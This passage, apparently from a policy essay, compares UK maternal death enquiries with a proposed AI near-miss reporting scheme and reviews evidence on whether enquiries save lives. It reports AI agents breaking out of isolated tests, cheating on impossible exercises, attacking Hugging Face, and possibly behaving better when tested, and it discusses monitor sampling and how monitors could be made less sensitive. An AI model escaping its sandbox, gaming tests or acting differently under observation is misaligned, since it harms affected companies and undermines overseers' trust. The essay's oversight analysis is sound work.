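Production monitoring usually combines fast filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower programs that recheck suspicious ones, and periodic log reviews that look for patterns both have missed. Even so, in the analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. These incidents are faults in a running service, which may be easier or harder to detect than the failures an enquiry would study, and the figure leaves out anything that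 neither people nor monitors noticed. But automatic alerts alone would have missed more than a third of the reported incidents, so an AI scheme should also have a short reporting form for users and deployers.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no near-miss scheme for AI comparable to UKOSS. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of events that nearly caused harm, but it cannot require monthly returns. The Linux Foundation's planned exchange deals mainly with security. By contrast, Ortega found that American incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research all cover near misses or early signs of harm.

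### Choosing a few hundred alerts from thousands

UKOSS keeps its workload manageable by studying rare conditions. Rarity would not limit the workload in the same way for AI companies, because even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real near misses are rare. Suppose a company's agents perform ten million tasks in a month, and 100 are near misses. The monitor catches 90 of these but also flags one in a thousand of the harmless tasks. Staff then have to review about 10,090 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are real near misses.

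Staff could read every alert that looks severe and a random sample of the rest. Say 200 look severe and 30 of those are real. Staff then read 500 of the other 9,890 and find three more. Scaling up gives about 59 real near misses among the alerts that look less severe, though anything from 20 to 170 is plausible. After reading 700 alerts, the company has 33 confirmed cases for assessors and a rough estimate of the total. If staff had read only the alerts that looked severe, they would have missed about two-thirds of the near misses that the monitor caught.

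Neither step would find the 10 near misses that the monitor failed to flag. Reading random unflagged tasks would be hopeless, because only 10 of almost ten million would be real cases. Planting known examples and counting how many the monitor catches would be more practical. If it caught 45 out of 50, it would probably catch between 79% and 96% of similar failures. It might still do much worse on failures that nobody had thought to plant.

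Alerts also come in clusters. One impossible exercise could set off thousands of alerts as copies of the same agent try to cheat, and a simple random sample would then be mostly alerts from that exercise. Staff should group alerts that seem to share a fault and read a few from each group.

The enquiry could also change the types of failure it studies over time, as UKOSS does with its list of conditions. For a year or two, every developer might report agents that tried to leave a test environment, and later they might report dangerous medical advice. For each case, the developer would also supply the two runs of the same task that started immediately before it and did not go wrong. Reviewers could compare these runs with the failures to see whether a missing instruction or a particular tool made failure more likely.

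The company should not choose which alerts outsiders see. OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave METR. An enquiry could avoid this by having each company lock its list of alerts at the end of each month, and only then telling it which randomly selected alerts to hand over.

### What a report of zero should contain

The European, California and New York laws require an incident report only when something has happened. If a company sends no reports, the authorities cannot tell whether its systems were safe, its monitors were broken or it decided that an event did not count. Requiring a report every month, even when the number of incidents is zero, would make somebody responsible for checking, and a false zero would be harder to explain away later than a missing report.

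A maternity ward can simply report 0 near misses, because staff would usually notice that a woman had nearly died. An AI company can have a near miss without anyone noticing, so its report should also state how many tasks it ran, how many it searched, which monitors it used and how well those monitors detected planted examples. A company that found nothing in a thousand tasks has learned much less than one that found nothing in ten million. The report should also list any records the company did not search, since Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts that contained an incident.

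Regulators should be careful about rewarding companies for low counts of near misses. Better monitoring raises the count, so a company that fears ranking badly could lower its total by making its monitors less sensitive. Sidhu and colleagues warn that companies already have to balance sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts. Checking whether companies report, and how well their monitors catch planted examples, would give them less reason to reduce sensitivity.

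### Near misses in tests and in real use

Pre-release tests may be the easiest place to find near misses, because developers keep detailed records of them and they involve less confidential information from users. But testers deliberately choose difficult situations, so the rate of near misses can be much higher in tests than in use. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 2% of impossible tasks and 0.01% of ordinary ones. If half of the test tasks are impossible, the overall rate in tests will be about 1%. If only one real task in a hundred is impossible, the rate in use will be about 0.03%, more than 30 times lower.

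The rate can also be higher in real use if a model detects tests and behaves better in them, or if users do things testers did not expect, such as talking to a chatbot for months.

Tests are therefore more useful for discovering a hazard than for estimating how often it will occur. When a test reveals a new kind of near miss, the developer could monitor for it in real use and report the results. Internal use would give an early indication of how often it occurs, since a company's staff give agents real work before customers do. But agents used internally may have wider access and weaker safeguards than a customer's, so the enquiry should publish separate rates for tests, internal use and public use.

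## Turning findings into changes

A maternal death report protects patients only when hospitals change what they do, and the people who write it do not run hospitals. One of the five national recommendations of September 2026 is for rapid access to antibiotics when staff suspect sepsis. That should mean a midwife can get the right drug within minutes for a woman with a fever on a postnatal ward at night, but several organisations have to act before this is possible.

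### From the writing group to the ward

The writing group for the infection chapter drafts the lessons. MBRRACE-UK published the report on 10 September 2026 and held an online conference the same day, where clinicians discussed how to put the findings into practice.

Different recommendations go to different bodies. Burn reports that the recommendation on operating theatres and staffing is for governments across the UK. NPEU's *New recommendations from the ongoing national enquiries into maternal health and care* (2025) lists regional maternal medicine networks, NICE and the public body that funds health research among that year's recipients.

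HQIP has summarised the five recommendations for 2026. For each one, the table adds who would probably have to act and something an auditor could count.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | What an auditor could count |
|---|---|---|
| Plan theatres and staffing for more caesareans and more complex pregnancies | Governments, then hospitals | Urgent caesareans that waited for a theatre or a team |
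| Let maternity services prescribe and provide contraception after birth | Hospitals and their funders | Women who wanted contraception and went home with it |
| Provide rapid antibiotics for suspected sepsis | Wards and hospital pharmacies | Minutes from suspicion to first dose |
| Prescribe urgently when a woman's medication has to change | Hospital clinics and family doctors | Days from the decision until she has the medicine |
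| Give consistent advice to women with complex medical conditions | Specialists in several departments | Women with one written plan that all their doctors can see |

A recommendation carries more weight once it becomes a standard. In January 2026 NHS England published the Maternal Care Bundle, which NPEU describes as covering blood clots, epilepsy, severe bleeding, mental health, and care in emergencies and before a woman reaches hospital. These areas match leading causes of death that MBRRACE-UK identified, according to NHS England's *NHS overhauls clinical standards to reduce maternal deaths* (2026). Hospitals report their progress to their own boards, and regional and national managers step in if progress falls short. The deadline for full adoption is March 2027, according to EMJ's *NHS Maternity Care Overhaul to Reduce Maternal Deaths*.

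*NHS sets new maternal care standards* reports that hospital trusts have a modest sum between them this year, up to £5 million, for equipment and for carrying out the bundle. Divided among the roughly 120 trusts with maternity units, that is up to about £42,000 each, close to the salary of one experienced midwife.

The five recommendations of September 2026 came too late for this first version of the bundle, so its deadline and checks do not yet apply to them. They also came at a busy time for trusts, which had until 25 September to assess themselves against 25 requirements in a separate maternity plan, according to Mills & Reeve's *Amos report* (2026). A national taskforce is due to publish another plan in December.

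### How seldom anyone follows up

Most enquiries do not follow up their recommendations after publishing them. Of the 13 maternal death enquiry systems that Jayakody and Knight reviewed, only five gave strategies for carrying out their recommendations, and only two routinely published follow-up on earlier ones. New Zealand's committee followed up every recommendation, but it did not measure whether women's health improved as a result. Jayakody and Knight read only documents in English, so they may have missed some follow-up. Knight leads the British enquiry, which makes the criticism more convincing.

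They also found five studies of what happened after other British enquiries. Enthusiastic clinicians carried out the four on medicine and surgery ad hoc, and the enquiry itself organised none of them. The clearest figure comes from mental health, where the national inquiry into suicide and homicide published 12 key recommendations for services in England and Wales in 2001. By 2006 the average service had adopted 7.2 of them, or 60%.

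That survey could not show how many of the 7.2 the services would have adopted anyway. Some of its questions were also about policies, which a hospital can have without its staff having read them.

### Lessons that come back

*Preventing Maternal Deaths* (Felker and Knight, 2026) summarises seven decades of enquiry findings and acknowledges that the lessons are not new. When the enquiry first looked specifically at health inequalities, in 1980, women in the poorest areas were dying at about twice the rate of women in the richest, and this was still true in 2022–24.

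During the flu pandemic that began in 2009, doctors were slow to give antiviral drugs to several pregnant women who died. A decade later, doctors refused to give the drug tocilizumab to some women with Covid-19 because the women were pregnant. In both pandemics, some women with failing lungs were not treated with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, or were referred too late for it to help.

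An enquiry into deaths could keep finding a mistake that had become much less common, because women whose doctors avoid it are more likely to survive and less likely to appear in the files. A recurring lesson therefore does not prove that nobody learned it. The figures on poverty are stronger evidence of failure because they compare death rates.

An enquiry cannot compel hospitals to follow its advice, and hospitals receive more advice than they can use. The National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation counted 895 recommendations on maternity and newborn care from 2014 to 2025, including 184 in 2021, or about one every two days. One regional official recalled telling colleagues that nobody could carry out one action plan, which had 400 actions.

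Much of the advice goes to organisations that lack the means to follow it. The investigation found that 692 of the recommendations were at least partly for hospital trusts and only 90 for the health department or NHS England. Only three recommendations concerned buildings. A trust can retrain its midwives, but it may not be able to pay for another operating theatre. Most recommendations also come without an estimate of their cost, according to HSSIB's *Recommendations but no action*, a 2024 report written with other national health bodies. Hospitals therefore tend to start with the ones they already have money for.

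Some advice is too vague to check. If a report tells a hospital to improve its culture, managers can say for years that they are working on it.

Improvements can also be lost when the people behind them leave. After a 2015 inquiry into deaths at Morecambe Bay, the local trust reported within a year that it had carried out all 18 recommendations addressed to it, and inspectors saw real progress. The inquiry's chair, Bill Kirkup, later said the progress was largely the work of the chief executive and the head of midwifery and did not last after they left. In 2025 inspectors rated the maternity services good for the first time since 2017. AI companies, where people change jobs often, should expect the same problem. Automatic checks stay in place until somebody removes them, so they are less vulnerable to resignations than precautions that depend on one careful engineer.

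### Advice that people can carry out

Some chapters of the South African enquiry's reports come with a guide that gives the reason for each action, who can help and who should act. The table shows the guide's advice on deaths from embolism, as Jayakody and Knight describe it, beside a version for AI failures in the same format.

| | Deaths from embolism | Break-ins during AI tests |
|---|---|---|
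| Reason | Substandard care may have contributed | Agents reached the internet from tests meant to be isolated |
| Action | Hold emergency drills | Before each run, have a program try to reach the internet from inside the test, and cancel the run if it succeeds |
| Who can help | District specialist teams | The company's security staff |
| Who should act | District and local primary care teams | The team running the test |

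The British enquiry's 2018 report added auditable indicators, measures a hospital can use to check its own compliance. For the AI example, the indicator could be the share of last month's runs with a record of a passed check. Kenya's enquiry attaches targets and timelines to its recommendations. In Malawi, a named person at each hospital follows up the recommendations from that country's enquiry. In Malaysia and Moldova, people with the authority to make changes help write the recommendations.

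Investigators disagree about how specific recommendations should be. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch told HSSIB that it used to issue hundreds of recommendations, many of which specified the action it wanted. It now describes the risk and lets the recipient, who usually knows the equipment better, choose the solution. Kirkup made only four broad recommendations after a later inquiry in East Kent because he thought long, detailed lists had failed. But the National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation found that broad recommendations are harder to carry out and monitor.

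An AI enquiry could specify the result and let engineers decide how to achieve it. For example, it could recommend that no agent under test be able to reach an outside system without permission, which an auditor can check.

Each recommendation should also have one named owner, who must accept it or publicly explain why not. A reply alone is not enough: coroners in England and Wales are entitled to a reply, but HSSIB found that usually nobody tracks what the recipient does afterwards. One family whose 22-month-old son had died found the replies from national bodies generic and had no way to challenge them.

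### Reports that arrive after the model has gone

The September 2026 report covers women who died between January 2022 and December 2024. When it appeared, its oldest cases were more than four and a half years old and its newest about 20 months. Changes on the ward take longer. The enquiry's last full chapter on blood clots, published in 2024, covered deaths from 2020 to 2022. Hospitals have until March 2027, seven years after the earliest of those deaths, to meet the bundle's standards on clots.

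ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on GPT-3.5. OpenAI moved it to GPT-4o in 2024 and to GPT-5 in August 2025. By July 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. An AI enquiry on the same timetable as the maternal death enquiries would have published its lessons from GPT-3.5 two months after that attack.

Investigators can work much faster on single cases. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after the attack ended, and the UK AI Security Institute spent 12 weeks on its own incident. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six months, and incidents are spread evenly over that time. A three-month review would then come out before the replacement in half of all cases, and a one-month review in five out of six.

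An AI enquiry could therefore publish a report on each case within about three months and a pooled report every year. The case reports would sometimes be wrong, because a cause that looks obvious in one incident may be absent from the next five. The enquiry should label them provisional and correct them in the annual report.

### Which lessons outlive a model

Some findings are specific to one model. Even if adding a sentence to Mythos 5's instructions usually stops it from attacking, the same sentence may have no effect on its successor.

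Findings about how people run the systems should last longer. Whichever model they use, testers will need to isolate their tests and check that the exercises can be solved. They will also need somebody to read the monitors and a person with the authority to stop a test at the first warning. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, three days after an outage its agents had caused. A rule keeping tests off until staff have found the agents' route out and confirmed it is closed would apply equally to a model from 2030.

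Medicine has a similar division. Advice about flu drugs was of little use against Covid-19, but the advice not to withhold treatment just because a patient is pregnant applied to both diseases.

Retiring a model does not prove that its fault has gone, because other models may share it, as the UK institute found with Mythos 5. The enquiry should keep each incident as a replay and have developers run it on new models. It could drop a lesson after several generations of models had passed the replay, and restore it if a later model failed.

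### Who could act on a finding

| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Retrain the model, isolate tests, require a second person to approve a restart | Precautions cost time while rivals move ahead |
| Deployers | Restrict what the model can do and check its output | They usually cannot see inside the model or change it |
| Standards bodies | Turn a recurring finding into a written procedure | Agreement can take years |
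| Insurers | Charge less for cover if a company can prove it takes a precaution | They may refuse to cover AI at all |
| Regulators | Make a precaution compulsory | Rules take time to write and may not apply abroad |

It often makes sense to send a finding to more than one organisation. After a methotrexate death, the developer could train its model to flag any daily dose of the drug. The firm that supplies the surgery's prescribing software could also make the program require a second confirmation for daily doses, whether a doctor or an AI model suggested them, and this check would still work if the model changed.

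Insurance already supports maternity safety in England. NHS Resolution, which covers hospital trusts against negligence claims, collects an extra contribution from them and returns it to those that meet ten safety standards. But trusts certify their own compliance, and in 2018 Shrewsbury and Telford received almost £1 million under the scheme while an independent review of deaths and injuries in its maternity units was under way. AI insurers would need better evidence than self-certification. A company that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some insurers may choose to avoid the risk altogether.

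### Checking that a fix works

When a developer says it has fixed a fault, outsiders should be able to test the claim. The simplest test is to replay the incident on the repaired model. But the developer may have trained the model on that incident, so the enquiry should also test it on variations kept secret from the developer. For the methotrexate case, the enquiry could change the drug, the wording on the bottle and the patient's illness. If the model passes only the original version, it has learned to handle that case but still has the underlying fault.

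The enquiry should also check whether a change has caused new harm. A model that began refusing to discuss methotrexate would pass every version of that test, but it would not help patients who need their weekly dose.

Procedures need a different kind of check. An inspector could plant a false alert showing that an agent had gained administrator access, then time how long staff took to pause the test. To check isolation, the inspector could try to break out of a random sample of test environments. If the inspector escaped from none of 60, up to 5% of all the environments could still have a way out (the rule of three, at 95% confidence). For a developer that runs 20,000 environments, that would be as many as 1,000, so an automatic check before every run would be safer than an occasional inspection.

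A fix that passes these tests may still fail at another company. The annual report could list each recommendation with its owner, the date of the last check and the result, so that readers could see which fixes had lapsed and which were never made.

### Alerts that go out before the report

Some dangers need a warning to every company at once. Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents on 13 July, and the UK institute noticed its own incident on 28 July. A short alert between those dates could have told everyone running similar tests that agents had attacked a real company, and advised them to check what their own agents could reach. The institute might then have reconsidered leaving internet access on.

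Such an alert could not have explained the attack, because METR did not publish its account of the impossible exercises and the imagined scorer until 26 August. It would have had to describe the risk without prescribing a full solution, as the air accident investigators now do.

The NHS has a version of this channel in its National Patient Safety Alerts, which, unlike the recommendations that HSSIB studied, set out actions that hospitals must take. It also has a new computer system that scans the data maternity teams routinely record for signs of trouble. That system grew out of Kirkup's East Kent inquiry and was introduced three years after his report, according to the National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation. An AI enquiry should build its alert channel before it needs one, because introducing it could also take years.

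The channel would need a small team on duty with the authority to send an alert after a single serious case, without waiting for a panel to agree on the cause. Every leading developer and test-builder would need a contact who answers at weekends, and the team should test this with practice messages. An alert should describe what defenders need to look for and, like the public report, leave out usable methods of attack. Recipients would confirm within a day that they had read it and report their findings within a week.

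Alerts also have to be rare. HSSIB found that hospitals struggle to pick out what matters from all the advice they receive, and engineers who get three urgent warnings a week will soon stop opening them. A sensible rule would be to send an alert only when the danger is serious, other organisations probably share it, and they can act on it within days. The team should also correct each alert as the facts change. In this case, it would have sent a second message in late August, telling testers to make sure that their exercises had solutions and that agents knew how the scoring worked.

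## Do confidential enquiries save lives?

Hospitals can carry out every recommendation an enquiry makes without saving anyone, if the advice is wrong or doctors would have made the same changes anyway. Researchers can only estimate how many women would have died without the enquiry by making a comparison, such as with an earlier period or a similar hospital, and some comparisons are much better than others.

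Knight and Tuffnell, who help run the British enquiry, write in *A View From the UK* that its recommendations have "very clearly led to improved outcomes for women". They cite the very low death rate from high blood pressure in pregnancy and a tenfold fall in maternal mortality over the enquiry's first 60 years or so.

### The fall in deaths since 1952

Felker and Knight's figures imply a smaller fall, of about sixfold, from 66 maternal deaths per 100,000 maternities in 1952–54 to 10.6 in 2009–11. By 2022–24 the rate had risen to 12.8.

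The steep fall in maternal deaths began in the 1930s, long before the enquiry. Cleaner deliveries and antibiotics cut deaths from infection. Blood transfusion and ergometrine, a drug that makes the womb contract, cut deaths from bleeding. The death rate fell by about 9% a year in the 15 years before the enquiry started, and by about 3% a year from 1952–54 to 2009–11. Deaths were already falling fast, so the later fall is poor evidence that the enquiry saved lives. The slowdown doesn't show that the enquiry was useless either, since the easiest improvements usually come first.

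Much else changed after 1952. Abortions killed 153 women in England and Wales in 1952–54, and at least 108 of those abortions were illegal. Parliament legalised abortion in most circumstances in 1967, and in 1982–84 no woman died from an illegal one. Fatal blood clots became less common once hospitals stopped keeping women in bed for days after a birth.

Knight and Tuffnell's example of high blood pressure has the same weakness. High blood pressure killed 246 women in 1952–54 and 14 in 2000–02. The enquiry probably helped. In its report for 1985–87, it asked doctors to reconsider magnesium sulphate, and trials later showed that this drug treats eclampsia better than the alternatives. But the trials might have persuaded doctors without the enquiry, and these deaths had fallen fastest before 1964.

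Changes in coverage and definition also complicate the comparison. Direct deaths fell from 1,094 in 1952–54 to 117 in 2022–24, but the earlier count leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the later one includes suicides, which the early enquiry did not class as direct. The modern enquiry also searches harder for unreported deaths, so the true fall may be larger than the recorded one.

The recent rise happened while the enquiry was publishing a report every year. Felker and Knight link part of it to the health of the women giving birth. The average age of mothers rose from 29.3 in 2008 to 30.9 in 2022, and the share of pregnant women who were obese rose from 21% in 2015–16 to 27% in 2024. That is a reasonable defence of the enquiry, but by the same reasoning, changes outside the enquiry can also explain a fall.

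### Blood clots after caesareans

A better test compares women a recommendation covered with women it left out. Britain unintentionally came close to running such a test in 1995.

Pregnancy makes blood clot more easily, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill within minutes. Doctors can lower the risk with injections of heparin, which slows clotting, or with compression stockings. During the 1980s the enquiry's reports increasingly urged doctors to give these treatments to more women at high risk. In 1995 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists published guidance on their use for caesareans, but not for vaginal births.

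The enquiry's report for 2006–08, *Saving mothers' lives*, includes a table of deaths from clots in the lungs, grouped by when they happened. It leaves out deaths after miscarriage or ectopic pregnancy, and three deaths whose timing was unknown.

| Period | After a caesarean | After a vaginal birth | During pregnancy or labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| 1988–90 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 1991–93 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
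| 1994–96 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 1997–99 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 2000–02 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 2003–05 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 2006–08 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Deaths after caesareans fell from 15 to 4 in the first full period after the guidance, while deaths after vaginal births stayed at 10. If the risk after a caesarean had not changed, each of those 19 deaths would have been about equally likely to fall in either period, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4, in either direction, is:

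2 × (1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876) ÷ 2¹⁹ = 1.9%

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 19 deaths could occur in the period with fewer deaths. Caesareans were becoming more common, so without a real change we would expect slightly more deaths in the later period. This makes the fall a little more impressive.

The calculation also makes the guidance look more effective by starting from the worst period in the table. An unusually bad period is often partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better whatever anyone does. The contrast with vaginal births is weaker evidence than it looks, because with numbers this small, a gap between the two groups as large as the one from 1994–96 to 1997–99 would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

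Using more of the table reduces the influence of the peak. Deaths after caesareans averaged 10.8 per period in the four periods before the guidance and 6.7 in the next three, while deaths after vaginal births rose from 5.8 to 8.3. Chance would produce a contrast that large only about 3–5% of the time, depending on the statistical test, so the guidance probably prevented some deaths.

The enquiry then noticed that the guidance had left out women who had normal births. In its report for 1997–99, it called for national guidelines on preventing clots in this group, and the college published them in 2004, covering pregnancy and labour as well. Deaths from all clots, including those in the brain, fell from 41 in 2003–05 to 18 in 2006–08. The previous low since 1985 was 30, and a fall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The drop in clot deaths was the main reason that the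 rate of direct deaths fell significantly, from 6.24 to 4.67 per 100,000.

The pattern of deaths fits fairly well with the new guidance having helped. Clots in the lungs killed 23 women during pregnancy, in labour or after a vaginal birth in 2003–05, and eight in 2006–08. Deaths after caesareans, which already had guidance, barely changed. None of the 16 women who died of these clots in 2006–08 had a history of clots, which suggests that doctors were identifying and treating such women. However, deaths in pregnancy had also dropped to six in 2000–02, before any guidance covered them, and then rose again.

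From 1985 to 2005, clots killed an average of 36 women in each three-year period. If the 2004 guidance caused the whole drop from that average to 18, it saved about six women a year. The enquiry deserves part of the credit because it counted the deaths, separated them by type of birth and asked for guidance. The college wrote the guidance, and thousands of doctors followed it. James Drife, who wrote the report's chapter on clots, was an assessor and so had an interest in the result, but he published the figures so others could check his conclusion.

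The improvement did not last. In 2020–22 clots were again the leading cause of maternal death, at more than twice the rate of any other direct cause. Felker and Knight found that 21% of the women who died from clots had a history of them, although women with that history had seemed to be getting treatment in 2006–08. A quarter died in the first three months of pregnancy, many before anyone had assessed their risk.

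### Two randomised trials

No one has run a trial of a national enquiry, which would be hard because every hospital in the country receives the report on the same day. Researchers have instead tested whether hospitals do better when they review deaths among their own patients. Cochrane, which assesses and combines medical evidence, searched for studies up to January 2019 and found only two that met its standards. It describes them in *Reviewing deaths to prevent mothers and children from dying in the future* (2020).

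The larger effect came from QUARITE, a trial in Senegal and Mali that Dumont, Fournier and colleagues (2013) report in *Quality of care, risk management, and technology in obstetrics*. They recorded births at 46 hospitals for a year, then randomly chose 23 of the hospitals to receive two years of help. They counted deaths again in the fourth year. The analysis covered 191,167 women.

Death review was only one part of the support the hospitals received. A doctor and a midwife from each chosen hospital attended a six-day course, with one day on reviewing deaths and three on emergency care. The other two days covered barriers to care and how to teach adults. The pair then trained their colleagues and set up a committee to review deaths. Outside experts visited every three months, and the pair took a refresher course each year.

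| Hospitals | Deaths per 1,000 women, with help | Deaths per 1,000 women, without help | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the capitals | 2.5, then 1.4 | 2.8, then 3.2 | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
| Regional | 18.1, then 15.5 | 13.3, then 10.2 | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| District | 16.1, then 9.5 | 8.8, then 9.9 | 0.65 (0.55–0.77) |
| All | 10.3, then 6.8 | 8.1, then 7.1 | 0.85 (0.73–0.98) |

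An odds ratio of 0.85 means the odds of dying fell 15% more in the hospitals that received help. Those hospitals had 356 deaths in the final year, so the package prevented about 63, although the interval runs from 7 to 132. Cochrane rates the certainty of this result as moderate and concludes that the package "probably" reduced deaths.

The hospitals that received help started with a higher death rate and ended with almost the same rate as the others. In the district hospitals, where the effect looks largest, the final rates were 9.5 and 9.9. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a bad year followed by a more typical one. Dumont and colleagues adjusted for differences in hospitals and patients, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The result from the capitals is more reassuring, because the two groups of hospitals there started with similar death rates, which then diverged.

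The regional hospitals showed no benefit, but the comparison there was less reliable. Of the seven regional hospitals in the group without help, four had started reviewing deaths anyway, with support from the government or international organisations, and five had introduced new guidelines.

*Effect of a facility-based multifaceted intervention on the quality of obstetrical care* (Pirkle, Dumont and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the package also improved the care women received. It scored the notes of 658 women at 32 of the hospitals against a list of 26 things staff should have done and recorded, such as taking the woman's blood pressure. The average score was 68.2% in hospitals with the package and 64.5% in the others. Most of the difference came from examinations on arrival and checks after the birth. This is the expected direction, but staff with better training may also write better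 notes, and nobody had scored the hospitals before the package was introduced.

The other trial, OPERA, took place in 95 French maternity units, where very few babies died to begin with. Some units received a visit to explain national guidelines, then held meetings to review cases in which a baby had died or become seriously ill. Cochrane found, with low certainty, that this may have made little or no difference to deaths around the time of birth. It probably reduced illness linked to poor care (odds ratio 0.62, interval 0.40 to 0.95). However, OPERA's main measure was the share of all reviewed cases, deaths included, in which care had been poor. This was 8.1% in the units with meetings and 10.6% in the others, a difference that chance could explain. The trial did not report deaths among mothers.

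Both trials combined reviews with training, so neither can show what the reviews achieved on their own. Cochrane warns that death reviews alone may not be enough to match QUARITE's results. It also found no studies of what reviews cost, and neither trial reported whether the review meetings did any harm, for example by humiliating staff. The World Health Organization nevertheless recommends death reviews in every hospital.

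QUARITE also helps to explain why British statistics are unlikely to settle the question. An enquiry that cut deaths by 15% would save about 15 women a year, but the fall would be slightly too small to distinguish from chance when comparing two three-year periods.

### Hospitals compared with their own past

Most other studies compare a hospital's death rate before and after it began reviewing deaths. The apparent effect can be large. *Impact of maternal death reviews at a rural hospital in Zambia* (Kabuya, Mataka and colleagues, 2020) reports that maternal deaths at a 175-bed hospital fell from 23 per 1,000 live births in 2007 to 8 in 2010–11.

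The share of women with infections who died fell from 63% to 10%. Part of that drop may come from diagnosing milder cases, because the hospital recorded 16 infections in 2007 and 63 over the two later years. But deaths from infection also fell, from ten in 2007 to three a year, so diagnosing milder cases can't explain the whole drop.

About one in five women who bled severely after birth died, both before and after the reviews began. The committee identified a blood shortage that it could not fix. The hospital often ran out, and the nearest blood bank, 240 kilometres away, frequently had none.

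The Zambian study had no comparison hospital, and 2007 may have been an unusually bad year. Kabuya and colleagues looked for changes in care that could explain the fall, such as fewer missed diagnoses. Several measures improved, but none by enough to rule out chance.

One bad year is less likely to distort a study of many hospitals. In *Quality-of-care audits and perinatal mortality in South Africa*, Allanson and Pattinson (2015) examined 163 hospitals and clinics that had each reviewed babies' deaths for at least five years. The death rate fell in 48, rose in 52 and showed no clear trend in 63. If reviews reliably saved lives, far more of these places should have improved. However, the study had no comparison group without reviews, so deaths might have risen even more without them.

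One small district hospital in that study reduced its death rate from 100 per 1,000 births to 12. If its staff had published their own results and nobody had looked at the other 162, readers might have concluded that reviews were very effective. The published studies of single hospitals and districts may give a similarly favourable impression, because hospitals with disappointing results have less reason to publish. For example, *Delivering interventions to reduce the global burden of stillbirths* describes a rural South African district where babies' deaths fell by about 40% between 1992 and 1995, from a peak, while the district was reviewing them.

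This makes it hard to trust the average of such studies. *Prospective study to explore changes in quality of care and perinatal outcomes* (Kirabira, Aminu and colleagues, 2020) cites a review that combined seven of them and found a 30% fall in babies' deaths. The reviewers considered most of the seven low quality.

Kirabira and colleagues studied reviews at their own hospital in Kampala and accounted for the trend in deaths before the reviews began. They found no clear effect on babies' deaths overall. Deaths in the first week after birth fell by 65% relative to the earlier trend, but that trend was estimated from only two years of data. The hospital also built an operating theatre near the maternity ward, assigned more midwives to the ward and bought equipment to help premature babies breathe. The reviews prompted some of these changes, as they are meant to, but a hospital with the money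 to make them might have improved without reviews.

### Services that followed the suicide inquiry's advice

The closest thing to a direct test of a national enquiry comes from mental health. Services in England and Wales adopted the suicide inquiry's recommendations at different times, so researchers could compare suicide rates before and after each service adopted them, and check whether rates also fell in services that had not adopted them.

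While, Bickley and colleagues (2012) did this for *Implementation of mental health service recommendations in England and Wales*. They studied nine of the inquiry's 12 recommendations and 12,881 suicides from 1997 to 2006 among people who had been in contact with services in the previous year. Three recommendations went with a statistically clear fall in suicides per 10,000 patients a year:

| Recommendation | Rate before | Rate after | Fall |
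|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team available 24 hours a day | 11.44 | 9.32 | 19% |
| Policy on patients with both mental illness and a drug or alcohol problem | 10.55 | 9.61 | 9% |
| Policy on reviewing each suicide and sharing information with the family | 11.59 | 10.48 | 10% |

Suicide did not fall significantly over a similar period in services that had not adopted a recommendation, so a national decline is a poor explanation for the fall in services that had. By 2006, services that had adopted at least seven recommendations had 9.13 suicides per 10,000 patients, compared with 11.03 in the rest.

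But the services chose whether to adopt the advice. A well-run service is more likely to have a crisis team and may also have fewer suicides for other reasons. A later study covering 1997–2012 gives some support to this worry, as it found that trusts with low staff turnover also had lower suicide rates (University of Manchester, *Improvements in NHS mental health care in England may have helped to reduce suicide rates*).

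While and colleagues also looked at suicide rates among the patients each recommendation was meant to help, which helps separate a real effect from general good management. The results were mixed. After services adopted the policy on drug and alcohol problems, the rate among patients with those problems barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.27. Crisis teams treat people outside hospital, but after they were introduced, the clear fall was among inpatients, from 16.39 to 11.68. This may be because the teams changed which patients were admitted. The rate among patients in the community went from 9.26 to 8.91, which could be chance.

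The most convincing match between a recommendation and a fall in suicides involved a physical change. The inquiry told hospitals to remove fittings that patients could use to hang themselves, such as rigid curtain rails, and suicides on the wards fell by 31% after they did so. The study did not give a comparable figure for wards that kept the fittings, but it is obvious how removing them could prevent suicides, which may not be true of a written policy.

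### Strong trials, distant comparisons

The studies differ both in how good their comparisons are and in how closely they resemble a national confidential enquiry.

| Evidence | Quality of the comparison | Closeness to a national enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| British death rate since 1952 | Poor: nothing to compare it with | The enquiry itself, mixed with everything else that changed |
| Zambian and Ugandan hospitals | Poor: one hospital each, with little earlier data | Distant: hospitals reviewing their own cases |
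| South African hospitals and clinics | Poor: none without reviews, but failures are included | Distant: hospitals and clinics reviewing their own cases |
| Guidance on blood clots | Fair: births that the guidance left out, but few deaths | Close: guidance that the enquiry had asked for |
| Suicide recommendations | Fair: services that did not adopt them, but by their own choice | Close: the inquiry's own recommendations |
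| QUARITE and OPERA | Good: random assignment | Distant: local reviews combined with training |

No study does well in both columns. The best trials tested reviews inside hospitals, with outside help that a national enquiry does not usually provide. The studies of national enquiries tested particular recommendations that had been adopted, so they provide little evidence about the many that were not.

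Enquiries probably save some lives when they identify an effective precaution and hospitals adopt it. The better estimates of the benefit are mostly between about 10% and 20%, far less than the long fall in maternal mortality might suggest. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the British enquiry's overall effect.

### What this predicts for AI

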